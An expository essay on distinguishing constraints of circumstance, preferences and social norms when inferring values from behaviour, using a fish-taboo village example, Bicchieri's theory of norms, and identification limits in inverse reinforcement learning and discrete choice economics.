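# Distinguishing what people cannot do from what they will not do when learning norms

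## What separates cannot from will not, and what is a norm?

When nobody in a group does something, its members may be unable to do it, may not want to, or may believe it is wrong. An observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell which is true. Economists, demographers, sociologists and psychologists have long tried to distinguish these explanations. Computer scientists now have the same problem, because they build systems that learn what people value from records of what people do.

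A newcomer wants to help a village where nobody eats fish, although it lies beside a lake full of them. Perhaps no household has a boat or a net, or the money to buy one. In that case, a small loan would let the villagers eat fish within weeks, and they would be glad of it. Perhaps they have tasted fish and dislike it. Then any boats she provided would go unused, and she would do better to ask what people would like to eat. Or perhaps fish is taboo. The villagers think nobody should eat it, and a family that did would find its neighbours unfriendly and its daughters hard to marry. Her boats might then do real harm, since a hungry family might use one and lose standing in the village.

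At real lakes, these explanations can be mixed. An empty fish-processing plant stands at Kalokol, on Lake Turkana in northern Kenya. The journalist John Oyuke presents it as a result of ignoring local people, since the Turkana are herders who traditionally do not fish. A joint Kenyan and Norwegian team gave a more complicated account in the evaluation that accompanies the Norwegian Ministry of Development Cooperation's *DUH's vurdering av evalueringsrapporten om fiskeriprosjektet i Turkana, Kenya* (1985). Some lakeshore groups had long fished in season, and herders from the interior looked down on them as poor and were reluctant to marry them. Yet from 1962 Oxfam, the Kenyan fisheries department and the missions gave nets and training to people whom drought had ruined, and at the peak more than 20,000 people lived from fishing. The freezing plant shut in 1981, a year after it opened, because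 freezing fish there made neither technical nor economic sense. Both the stigma and the shortage of nets were real, but the empty plant is poor evidence for either. Catching fish to sell is also different from eating it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Herders Turn to Fishing in the Desert Amid Severe Drought* (2023) describes herders taking up fishing again as their animals die.

A *constraint of circumstance* is a physical, economic, legal or informational limit that makes an action impossible or very difficult for a person, such as having no boat or not knowing that the fish are safe to eat. A *preference* is what a person would choose among the available options if no norm applied to the choice. A *social norm* is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should. Others often enforce it with *sanctions*, which are responses that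 penalise a breach, from a frown to a fine.

### Bicchieri's account of norms

The definition of a social norm is essentially the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's, and its details matter because many regularities look like norms but are not.

In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2016) uses a broader idea of preference than the one just given. To prefer something, in her sense, is to be disposed to choose it, all things considered. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it therefore prefers vanilla, even though he likes chocolate better. Likewise, a villager who longs for fish but fears her neighbours "prefers" millet. This definition is useful for predicting what people will do, but it can mislead the newcomer, who needs to separate the norm from the preference, because it includes the norm's influence in the preference.

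Bicchieri adds the idea of a *conditional* preference, meaning that a person would choose differently if her beliefs about other people changed. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others in the group do. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do, which can differ from one's own moral view. A villager may see nothing wrong with fish and still be sure that everyone else does. The "ought" also has to be more than advice. Friends may think a man ought to diet for his health, but they will not punish him for eating cake.

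The others who count are the person's *reference network*, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to her for that choice. They may live far away, so an observer who watches her neighbours may be watching the wrong people.

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it and that most people in that network believe they ought to follow it.

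Suppose the villagers eat millet and goat because both are easy to get and filling. The villagers know that their neighbours eat the same food, but that isn't their reason for eating it. If half the village switched to fish, that alone would give the rest no reason to switch. This is a *custom*, a pattern that people follow because it meets their needs, as when they use umbrellas in the rain. *Norm nudging and twisting preferences* (Bicchieri, 2023) gives the Italian habit of morning coffee as another example.

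Suppose instead that a young man avoids fish because the people he admires avoid it, though nobody would scold him for eating it. He is following a *descriptive norm*, for which empirical expectations are enough. If he learned that the people he admires now eat fish, he would start eating it too. Fashions and traffic conventions work the same way. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, drivers changed sides together because each expected the others to do so.

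A villager who follows a social norm against eating fish would have to believe both that others now eat it and that they no longer think it wrong before she ate it herself. Someone for whom the rule is an *unconditional moral rule* would go on refusing fish even if every neighbour ate it with a clear conscience. Bicchieri classifies a rule as social or moral by why a person obeys it, not by its content, so the same prohibition can be a social norm for one villager and a moral rule for her neighbour. To tell the two apart, she suggests listening to how people excuse a lapse. A man who defends an unfair division by saying that others are unfair too has shown that his fairness was conditional.

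Her earlier and stricter formulation, in *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006), makes the structure plainer. Let *R* be a rule for situations of type *S* in a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who know that the rule exists and applies to *S*, and who prefer to conform on condition that:

- (a) they believe that enough of *P* conforms; and either
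- (b) they believe that enough of *P* expects them to conform, or
- (b′) they believe that enough of *P* expects them to conform, prefers that they do, and may sanction their behaviour.

People who meet this description are conditional followers. The population follows the norm only if enough of them believe the conditions hold. A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it, and counting behaviour would not reveal such a norm.

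In this version *S* has to be a situation of mixed motives, in which people can gain by cooperating but also by cheating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does. Bicchieri's norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third, and being cheated last, so she cooperates if she expects cooperation and defects if she expects defection. The 2016 definition doesn't require mixed motives. The village example fits only this looser definition, because a fish taboo may protect nobody's interests. Bicchieri makes the same observation about child marriage, where waiting to marry off a daughter hurts only the girl and her family but still draws blame from everyone else.

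A norm can survive even when most of its followers dislike it, because conformity depends on beliefs about others. In what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, each person assumes that others conform because they approve, and then conforms too, which misleads others in the same way. Bicchieri discusses survey figures that might be an example. In Sudan in 2006, 89.3 percent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone female genital cutting, and 23.7 percent supported it. In Chad in 2004, the two figures were 44.9 and 49.4 percent. Bicchieri gives three possible explanations for the gap in Sudan. The women may have misjudged one another's views, they may have known those views and felt forced to conform, or the practice may have been so common that few considered doing without it. The surveys measured attitudes but not expectations. Survey tools based on her theory are meant to fix this omission.

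### Are sanctions what makes a norm?

A rival tradition defines norms by the penalties for breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the political scientist Robert Axelrod as holding that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. The sociologist James Coleman equated a norm with a set of sanctions that direct behaviour. These definitions appeal to observers because they can see punishment but not expectations.

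The objections are fairly strong. Anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions, and people often go on complying when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. Punishing also burdens whoever does it, so the theory has to explain why anyone bothers. Axelrod's answer is a further norm that tells people to punish, but then the theory has to explain why anyone enforces that norm. Sanctions have a smaller role in Bicchieri's formulation. Condition (b′) includes them for people who need the threat, while (b) covers people who regard the expectation as legitimate and feel bound by it without sanctions. Malle, Bello and Scheutz, who study how robots might learn norms, take a similar view in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019). They hold that a norm requires people to follow an instruction and to demand that others in the group follow it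 too. Putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but nobody demands it.

If a norm is only a schedule of penalties, then a taboo is just another drawback to eating fish, and there is no longer a difference between "cannot" and "will not". There is also a practical problem. Where everyone obeys the taboo, nobody eats fish, so nobody gets shunned, and the newcomer could live in the village for a year without seeing a sanction. Malle and colleagues note that obeyed prohibitions typically leave no behaviour to observe, and that people voice disapproval less often in societies where compliance is high. Bicchieri had already concluded in 2006 that an observer cannot tell whether an action is missing because of a prohibition or for some other reason without finding out what people believe and expect.

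### Why the lines blur

None of this gives clean boundaries. Most economic limits are prices and not walls. A villager with no boat could sell her goats and buy one, and when she says that she can't fish she means that it would cost too much. A sanction is a cost too. Put crudely, the net value of a fish dinner to her is

*net value* = *v* − *c* − *k*

where *v* is how much she likes fish compared with millet, *c* is what it costs her to get it, and *k* is what she expects the neighbours' disapproval to cost her. Let *v* be 5, *c* be 8 and *k* be 0, and she is a poor woman who would love some fish, with a net value of −3. Let *c* be 0 and *k* be 8, and she is a woman with a boat who fears her neighbours, again at −3. Someone with no costs at all who mildly dislikes fish can stand at −3 as well. Only the total shows in what they eat.

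The costs still differ in their source, and so in what would remove them. A boatbuilder who raises his price isn't judging what anyone eats, and a loan is enough to solve the problem. The neighbours' disapproval depends on what they believe people ought to do, and it lasts until enough of them change their minds and know that the others have. Comparing costs also describes some people badly. A villager who obeys because she thinks the rule is right may incur no *k* at all, and might refuse any sum to break it. Treating her conviction as a cost predicts what she eats well enough but misrepresents her reasons.

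The same taboo can be a commitment for one villager and a burden for another. For a villager who complies only out of fear, it is an obstacle that she would like somebody to remove. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses such cases in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), arguing that norms can act as taxes or subsidies on behaviour and that people may deplore the norms that govern them but have almost no power to change them alone.

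Sunstein's deeper objection is to the idea of preference itself. He writes that a choice reflects an "unruly amalgam" of tastes, values, beliefs, emotions, whims and responses to existing norms. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. Some drivers first saw a stranger pick up litter and put it in a bin, and almost none of those who noticed the flyer dropped it on the street. More than a third of the drivers who had not seen this dropped theirs. Saying that the two groups had different preferences about litter would explain very little. Sunstein concludes that attempts to discover what people would want if social norms did not exist are "doomed to failure."

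That counts against defining preference as what a person would choose if no norm bore on the choice. A woman who grew up under a fish taboo may find the smell of fish disgusting, and it is hard to say whether the disgust is her own or a product of the taboo. Sunstein seems right if the definition requires imagining her without any norm she ever learned. But the newcomer can ask whether she would eat fish if this one rule lapsed and the rest of village life stayed the same. That question has an answer, even if it is hard to get. If her disgust would outlast the rule, it now works as a preference, wherever it came from. The definition is therefore still usable for one norm at a time, though some cases will be unclear.

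### Two ways of getting it wrong

Reading a *constraint as a norm* means assuming that people don't do something because of a moral commitment when in fact they can't do it. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes a case from California. A Mexican man with HIV, whose wife had died of AIDS, was not bringing his HIV-positive four-year-old son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians assumed that he understood the disease in some radically different cultural way. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He was a very badly paid bus driver who often worked late-night shifts, and he had no time. The mistake harmed the boy, who was missing care, because clinicians who blame culture have no reason to offer an appointment that fits a bus driver's hours.

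Reading a *norm as a constraint* means mistaking a moral commitment for an obstacle that the person would like removed. Bicchieri gives the example of campaigns to get mothers to breastfeed immediately after birth. The organisers treated the problem as a lack of information and taught mothers about the benefits of early breastfeeding and the danger of giving newborns water, which was often contaminated. Such campaigns failed where the practice rested on social expectations, and newborns there went on drinking the water. A young mother who believed all of this still had to face her mother-in-law's anger, other women's scorn, and accusations that she was risking her child's life.

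This second error does more harm when the helper succeeds than when she fails. Suppose the newcomer decides that the villagers don't eat fish because they can't afford it, and during a famine she mixes fish meal into their rations without telling them. When the villagers eat the rations, those who hold the taboo as a moral rule unknowingly break it, because the newcomer thought she was removing an obstacle.

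### Inferring goals from choices

A machine can make both mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system instead gets a record of what somebody did and has to infer the reward function that would explain it.

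Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines the parts of the problem. A *state* is the situation a person is in, such as noon, hungry, with millet in the store. An *action* is something she can do there. A *transition rule* gives the chance that each action leads to each next state. The *demonstrations* are a log of states, actions and the states that followed. The log does not include rewards, and the task is to recover them. Economists have studied the same problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice, for instance to recover what workers value from the jobs they accept. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, their model and the common "maximum entropy" form of inverse reinforcement learning are identical.

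Both allow for the fact that people are not perfectly consistent. For a single choice in state *s*, the usual formula makes the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(β × its reward):

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *r*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*s*, *a′*))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action *a′* that the person could have taken. The number β measures how closely her choices track her rewards. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. Where actions have later consequences, the formula replaces the immediate reward with a long-run value, which is the reward now plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. (Kang fixes the noise scale at 1 and uses β for the discount rate instead.) Economists attribute the noise to random shocks, unseen by the observer, that change the value of each option. Computer scientists attribute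 it to a bonus for keeping one's choices varied. Both explanations give the same formula, and Kang shows that no one could tell from a log of behaviour which is correct.

Suppose a villager chooses between millet and fish, and millet's reward is higher by 2. She eats fish at about 12 percent of meals if β = 1, and at about 0.25 percent if β = 3. An inverse learner works backward from her choices to the rewards. If it assumes β = 1 and sees her eat fish at 12 of 100 meals, it infers that millet's reward is higher by about 2.

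But in the village the count is zero. No finite gap in reward makes the probability exactly zero, so the best-fitting gap grows until one of the programmer's assumptions limits it, and the system concludes that she loathes fish. It reaches that conclusion only because it counted fish among her options. The sum should cover only her *choice set*, the options she knew about and could have taken. If she has no boat, fish is not in that set, and a thousand meals without fish don't show how much she would enjoy it. If she has a boat but fears her neighbours, fish is in the set, and the inferred reward includes their disapproval as though it were her own taste. Malle and colleagues raised a related worry that when a robot learns only from observed patterns or sanctions, the behaviour it learns to treat as best may reflect a norm, but may equally reflect a desire, a habit, or a fact of anatomy such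 as the convenience of walking upright.

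## Why can behaviour alone not show which is at work?

Suppose a meal of fish is worth 2 to a villager, a meal of millet is worth 1, and β is 1. If she can get fish and no rule forbids it, she will eat it at *e*² / (*e*² + *e*) of her meals, or 73 percent, according to the formula above. An observer gets a log of 100 of her meals, all of them millet.

If she has no boat, fish is outside her choice set, so the log was certain to show no fish. If she has a boat but a taboo lowers the value of eating fish by 6, fish is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her, and she eats it at 1 / (1 + *e*⁵) of her meals, or 0.67 percent. The chance that she eats no fish in 100 meals is then 0.9933¹⁰⁰, or about 0.51. The log is therefore only about twice as likely if she has no boat as it is under the taboo. An observer who started out thinking the taboo three times as likely as the missing boat should still consider the taboo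 more likely.

She may instead have a boat, be under no taboo, and dislike fish so much that a meal of it is worth −4 to her. She would then also eat fish at 0.67 percent of meals, so any record of her meals is equally probable under the dislike and the taboo.

With a longer log, an observer can distinguish the missing boat from the taboo. After 1,000 fishless meals, about a year's worth, the odds favour the missing boat by more than 800 to 1. But the observer cannot distinguish the taboo from the dislike, however long the log is. Economists call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind available could not separate two explanations.

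The 800 to 1 figure is fragile too, because it depends entirely on the slips that a villager under a taboo should have made by now. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the random shocks in economists' models guarantee such slips, because they give every feasible option some chance of being chosen. If β is 3, the villager under the taboo eats fish about once in 3.3 million meals, so a year of eating only millet is no evidence about boats. Someone who follows an unconditional moral rule may never slip. And if the villager could hire a boat, at a price that takes 6 off the value of each fish meal, the constraint would also give fish a value of −4, and all three explanations would predict the same log.

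### Changes that tell them apart

The explanations do predict different behaviour if circumstances change. The newcomer could give every household a free boat, find a way for people to eat out of their neighbours' sight, or do both. The table gives the percentage of meals at which the villager would eat fish in each case.

| What keeps her from fish | Now | Free boat | Privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
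| She has no boat | 0 | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| A taboo, and neighbours who would see her | 0.67 | 0.67 | 73 | 73 |
| A taboo that she has internalised | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| She dislikes fish | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No boat, and neighbours who would see her | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 73 |

Free boats alone have a large effect only if getting a boat was the whole problem. Privacy works only if the rule depends on being seen and the villager believes that nobody will find out. Whichever of these changes the newcomer tries, a woman who would feel the 6 as guilt when eating alone behaves just like a woman who dislikes fish. To tell them apart, the newcomer would need to observe some other behaviour, such as whether the woman objects when her children eat fish.

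In the last row, testing one change at a time can mislead. A newcomer who hands out boats sees the villagers eat almost no fish. If she takes the boats back and tries privacy, she sees them eat none. She could reasonably conclude that they dislike fish, though they would eat it at most meals if they had both boats and privacy.

Observing people's choices in private does reveal norms in real markets. In *Scabs*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) found that workers accepted jobs at reduced wages in private but turned them down in public, because they feared sanctions. An economist who saw only the public refusals might have concluded that the workers didn't want the jobs at that wage.

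One of the main reasons to infer preferences is to predict the effect of a change that nobody has made yet. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied too little to estimate the effect of a cut from past data, so economists estimated what Danes want from cars and computed how they would respond to other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The newcomer wants to make the same kind of prediction about boats, but her log of 100 meals favours a forecast of 73 percent over one of 0.67 percent by at most about 2 to 1.

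### Rewards that produce the same choices

In general, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Adding the same amount to the reward of every option at a meal changes no choices, so the villager still picks fish 73 percent of the time when the rewards are 102 for fish and 101 for millet. From a log, we can infer how fish compares with millet, but not whether she enjoys her meals. Rewards and β also enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves her behaviour unchanged. An estimate that a taboo lowers the reward by 6 therefore depends on how much noise we assume.

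When actions have later consequences there is more freedom, and it bears directly on norms. Take any reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and let Φ be any bounded function that attaches a number to each state. Kang shows that the altered reward

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ E[Φ(*s′*)]

leads to exactly the same choices. Here *s′* is the state that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and γ is the weight a person gives to the next period compared with this one. The added terms raise the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(*s*) once she takes the future into account, so the comparison between actions does not move.

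Suppose villagers eat one meal a day, and anyone who eats fish spends the next day in disgrace, shut indoors with only millet, before returning to favour. Let γ be 0.75. One villager values fish at 2 and millet at 1, but she dreads disgrace so much that millet eaten in disgrace is worth −7 to her. That loss of 8 tomorrow counts as a loss of 6 today, so she hardly ever eats fish. Another villager dislikes fish, valuing it at −4, and doesn't mind disgrace, so millet is worth 1 to her on any day. Setting Φ to 8 for a day in disgrace and to 0 for an ordinary day turns the first villager's rewards into the second's. Both eat fish at about 0.7 percent of the meals where they have the choice, and nobody could tell them apart from any record of their lives under these rules. If the neighbours stopped shunning people, only the villager who likes fish would eat it more often.

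Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving that, if the transition rule and γ are fixed, two rewards produce the same choices only if they differ by a term of this form. The analyst can remove this remaining ambiguity by choosing an *anchor*, an action whose reward the analyst sets in every state. The other rewards then follow from the choice probabilities. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst writes its cost into the model.

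Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true of behaviour under the existing rules. But in the village the natural anchor is millet, and an analyst who gives millet the same value on every day has assumed that disgrace doesn't hurt. The method will then infer that the villager dislikes fish and predict, perhaps wrongly, that she would keep avoiding it if the shunning stopped.

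Some machine-learning methods try to learn the split between reward and Φ instead of having it declared. Kang examines one of them, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and finds that it succeeds only under narrow conditions. One is that rewards attach only to states, not actions. A rule against an act violates this condition unless the programmer redescribes the act as a state, such as "has just eaten fish".

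More data does not help with any of this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, which is about as fast as one could hope for. But their measure of error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. If a combination has no effect on behaviour, any error in it counts as zero and can remain no matter how many demonstrations are collected.

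### When people do not act on what they want

To infer the villager's reward from a log, an observer needs several things that the log does not contain. She needs the villager's choice set and the transition rule as the villager understands it, since someone who wrongly believes that the fish are poisonous will avoid them however much she would enjoy the taste. She also needs γ, because a person who cares little about the future will risk a disgrace that would deter her neighbour. Finally, she needs to know how the villager's wants lead to actions. The formula with β assumes that people make mistakes at random, and make them less often when they would lose more reward. Real people also procrastinate, forget, and stick with what they know.

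Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, focus on the link between what a person wants and what that person does. They assume an observer who knows the environment perfectly and can already predict every action the person will take. They call the link a *planner*, a function *p* that takes a reward *R* and returns a policy π (a rule for what to do in each state). The observer must split the policy into a planner and a reward such that *p*(*R*) = π.

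Any reward is compatible with any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that returns it no matter what reward goes in. This result has been compared to Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless a further premise connects them.

Three of the paper's splits between what a person wants and how she acts on it can be illustrated by a woman in the village who never eats fish. She might want nothing and act by rote. She might want exactly what she does at each moment, so that every meal of millet is a complete success. Or she might want the opposite of everything she does and always act against her own wishes. The true explanation also has a mirror image that fits the same behaviour. If a reasonably sensible woman avoids fish because she dislikes it, her behaviour is equally consistent with loving fish and reliably acting against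 her own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe how much an agent could lose because of this ambiguity. *Regret* is the value an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one for the true reward. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an agent does without knowing the reward, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Watching a person in more environments can remove some of the ambiguity about their rewards if they are rational, but it does not necessarily remove the ambiguity that arises when they may not be.

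Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse woman, however absurd she seems, so an observer still can't tell whether the woman likes fish or loathes it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any planner and reward that fit the policy contain enough information to reproduce it, since a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward. So no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd splits, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. The mirror image takes only a few lines as well, because it just reverses two signs.

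They also argue, but do not prove, that the true split is more complicated than the odd ones. In one experiment they cite, people looked at the last digits of their social security numbers before saying what they would pay for various goods, and the digits changed their offers. A realistic planner has to include that bias and its different strengths for chocolate and wine, but this detail doesn't make the policy any easier to describe. The argument has a technical weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true split is the shortest. The proof about the odd splits covers only "reasonable" languages, which can express the few basic operations briefly.

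Ruling out the perverse woman requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data, even though hardly anyone would design a system that took her seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. They point out that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this sort.

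Milder versions of the problem remain under any sensible assumption. A villager who grew up without fish may never have considered eating it, though she would like it if she tried it. Her log is the same as that of a woman who considered fish and rejected it. Varying what is on offer would not always settle such cases. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that three models of imperfectly rational choice remain unidentified even when the analyst sees a choice from every possible menu.

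Choosing the simpler explanation does not resolve the fish example either. The villager can be described with one number, a value of −4 for fish, or with two, a value of 2 and a penalty of 6. Both descriptions fit her behaviour equally well, so a system that prefers short explanations will always infer a dislike, even in villages with a taboo.

### What a group's choices add

The example so far has involved only one villager. In *Choice and welfare under social constraints*, Ribeiro (2026) studies what an analyst can safely infer about the preferences of people in a group who all choose under a constraint that the analyst knows only imperfectly. Ribeiro finds that varied choices within the group and more information about the constraint both help to recover these preferences, while uniform choices make them harder to recover.

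Suppose the same limits apply to everyone in the village, and ignore random slips. If 30 out of 100 villagers eat fish, then fish must be available and permitted, so the other 70 could have eaten it and evidently prefer millet. If all 100 eat millet, the number who would rather have fish could be anything from 0 to 100. An observer in this village therefore learns least about preferences when everyone behaves the same way, even though uniform behaviour looks like the clearest sign of a shared value.

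Knowing something about the constraint also helps. Suppose there are three foods, fish, goat and millet, and the newcomer has learned that the village forbids at most one. If everyone eats millet, she can conclude that each person prefers millet to at least one of the other two, but not which one. Once she sees a few people eat goat, she knows that goat and millet are both permitted. She can then tell who prefers goat to millet and who prefers millet to goat, but not whether fish is forbidden or people just like it less.

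This reasoning works only if the villagers all face the same limits. If the 30 who eat fish are the 30 who own boats, their meals are no evidence of what the other 70 want. On Lake Turkana, an observer who grouped the lakeshore people with the herders who looked down on them would have concluded that the herders felt free to eat fish, when they may not have.

Economists have worked out how much can be learned about preferences when people's options differ and nobody recorded them. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, derive the whole set of preference distributions that fit a population's choices when the analyst has limited information about which options each person had. The analyst is left with a range of possible answers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) shows that knowing the minimum size of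 people's choice sets can be enough to narrow down their preferences. If every villager has at least two of the three foods and chooses the one she likes better, nobody eats the food she likes least. So if 40 percent of villagers eat goat, at most 60 percent can rank it last. If nobody eats fish, all of them could rank it last, so this reasoning sets no limit on how many do.

*Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* proves that an analyst can recover both preferences and hidden limits on choice if the data include two sets of *instruments*, which are outside factors that shift one part of the problem without affecting the other. The paper applies the method to admissions for kidney dialysis in California, where a clinic may not take every patient who wants to come. In the village, a storm that wrecks boats is a good instrument because it changes who can get fish but not how much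 anyone likes the taste. It would not separate a taboo from a dislike, because both affect how much people want fish when they can get it.

### Judging whether people are better off

The ambiguity matters most when someone uses people's choices to decide what would be good for them. Rawat and Rust give the usual formula for the expected value of a set of options, which is log Σ exp(*r*) for a single choice when β is 1. A villager who likes fish but can get only millet has a value of 1 per meal. A boat would raise this to log(*e*² + *e*) = 2.31, a gain of 1.31. For a villager who dislikes fish, access to it adds less than 0.01. A villager who likes fish, owns a boat and fears her neighbours would gain almost nothing from a second boat, but about 1.31 per meal if the taboo ended. Her recorded choices are identical to those of the villager who dislikes fish, who would gain nothing if it ended.

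Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare without assuming that people are rational. Roughly, one option ranks above another if people never choose the other when the first is available. The rule allows for inconsistent choices, but it assumes that the analyst knows which options were available. An analyst who sees a lake full of fish and counts fish among the villagers' options will find that nobody chooses it over millet. The rule then ranks millet unambiguously above fish for them, which implies that a loan for boats would waste money. Ribeiro argues that standard ways of judging welfare from choices can mislead in this way when people face social constraints that the analyst hasn't observed.

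Even a model that predicts behaviour correctly may not show why people behave as they do. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) studies people whose choices depend on what those around them do, using experimental data on mosquito nets in rural Kenya. Different mechanisms can produce the same measured influence of neighbours and still imply different effects of a policy on welfare. A family might buy a net because the neighbours' nets showed that they work, or because it would be embarrassing to be the only house without one. A subsidy could lead to the same number of purchases in both cases, but it would benefit the embarrassed family less. In such cases the paper's method gives bounds on the welfare effect rather than a single figure.

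### Prices before tastes

If behaviour can't settle the question, an observer needs a policy about where to look first. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker advise explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, and treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They think that someone who explains a difference by tastes has stopped working on the problem, and they call such explanations a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has bogged down.

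Stigler and Becker use "price" to mean more than what a shop charges. A household combines goods, time and skill to produce what it wants, and the full cost of doing so is a *shadow price*. People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker reply that practice makes people better at appreciating music, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation and its shadow price falls. Similarly, a family that owns a boat may lack firewood to smoke the catch or anyone who knows how to clean a fish, so the shadow price of a fish dinner is still high.

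Stigler and Becker treat custom as an investment. Gathering information and making decisions takes effort, so people are often better off doing what worked before. When conditions change for good, the young usually change their ways more than the old. Stigler and Becker suggest that this is because older people have skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years in which new skills could be worth the effort of learning. The more common explanation is that older people are more attached to tradition.

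This is good advice against reading a constraint as a norm. Culture is an easy explanation to reach for, because almost any behaviour fits it. The clinicians who blamed culture for a boy's missed appointments would have done better to ask about his father's wages and shifts. Stigler and Becker mention a similar case, the question of why so few Jews were farmers. Their friend Reuben Kessel suggested that people whom persecution had often forced to flee would put their money into skills they could take with them, and not into land. What might pass for a cultural distaste for farming becomes a sensible response to danger. (They add that someone could still ask why these people remained Jews, which the price of land does not explain.)

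But the advice is biased towards the opposite error. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and when shadow prices include time, skill, knowledge and social standing, a determined economist can find one to explain nearly any behaviour. They account for social pressure by treating distinction as something people produce and consume. People feel forced to follow a new fashion, they argue, because those who adopt it first lower everyone else's standing. A taboo would be another such price, and an adviser who sees it that way will naturally look for ways to lower it. Nothing in the method would help her recognise the villagers who think it wrong to eat fish.

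*Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) describes tastes as intractable but indispensable. Economists need them to predict what people will choose and to judge social arrangements, which must compromise between people who want different things.

The advice is most useful for deciding what to check first. Finding out what a net costs and who knows how to clean fish might take the newcomer an afternoon, whereas wrongly assuming a taboo could leave people hungry for years. Stigler and Becker also suggest when to stop checking, because they concede that behaviour that stays the same as prices and incomes change might contradict their approach. If fish comes to take little money, time and skill to get and prepare, and the villagers still eat millet, the newcomer should stop looking for prices and start considering what the villagers like and what they think is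 right.

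## What happens when the obstacle is removed?

Giving every household a free boat is one case of a general test, in which an observer removes one obstacle, leaves people and their rules as they are, and sees whether behaviour changes. Governments have in effect run this test by building millions of latrines for people who had none.

### Ready, willing and able

Demographers have a simple model of what to expect when an obstacle is removed. In 1973 Ansley Coale, trying to explain why European couples had begun to have fewer children, proposed that people take up a new behaviour only when they are ready, willing and able. Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft (2001) turned his idea into a mathematical model in *Ready, Willing, and Able*. A person is *ready* if the behaviour would bring her more advantages than disadvantages, *willing* if she finds it morally and socially acceptable, and *able* if she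 has the means. These conditions roughly correspond to preferences, norms and constraints of circumstance.

Suppose a village has 100 people who would all enjoy fish. Thirty have the boats needed to catch it, and 50 see nothing wrong with eating it. If boat owners are as likely as anyone else to object to eating fish, 15 people eat it. Giving everyone a boat would raise that number to 50, because the other 50 would still object. Persuading everyone that fish is acceptable, without giving out boats, would raise it to 30. Only both changes together would get all 100 people eating fish.

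Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft give each person a score from 0 to 1 on each condition, and the lowest score determines what she does:

*S* = min(*R*, *W*, *A*)

Someone who scores 0.9 for readiness, 0.8 for ability and 0.3 for willingness has an overall score of 0.3, and raising her ability would not change it. If acting requires a score above 0.5, she will not act until her willingness rises.

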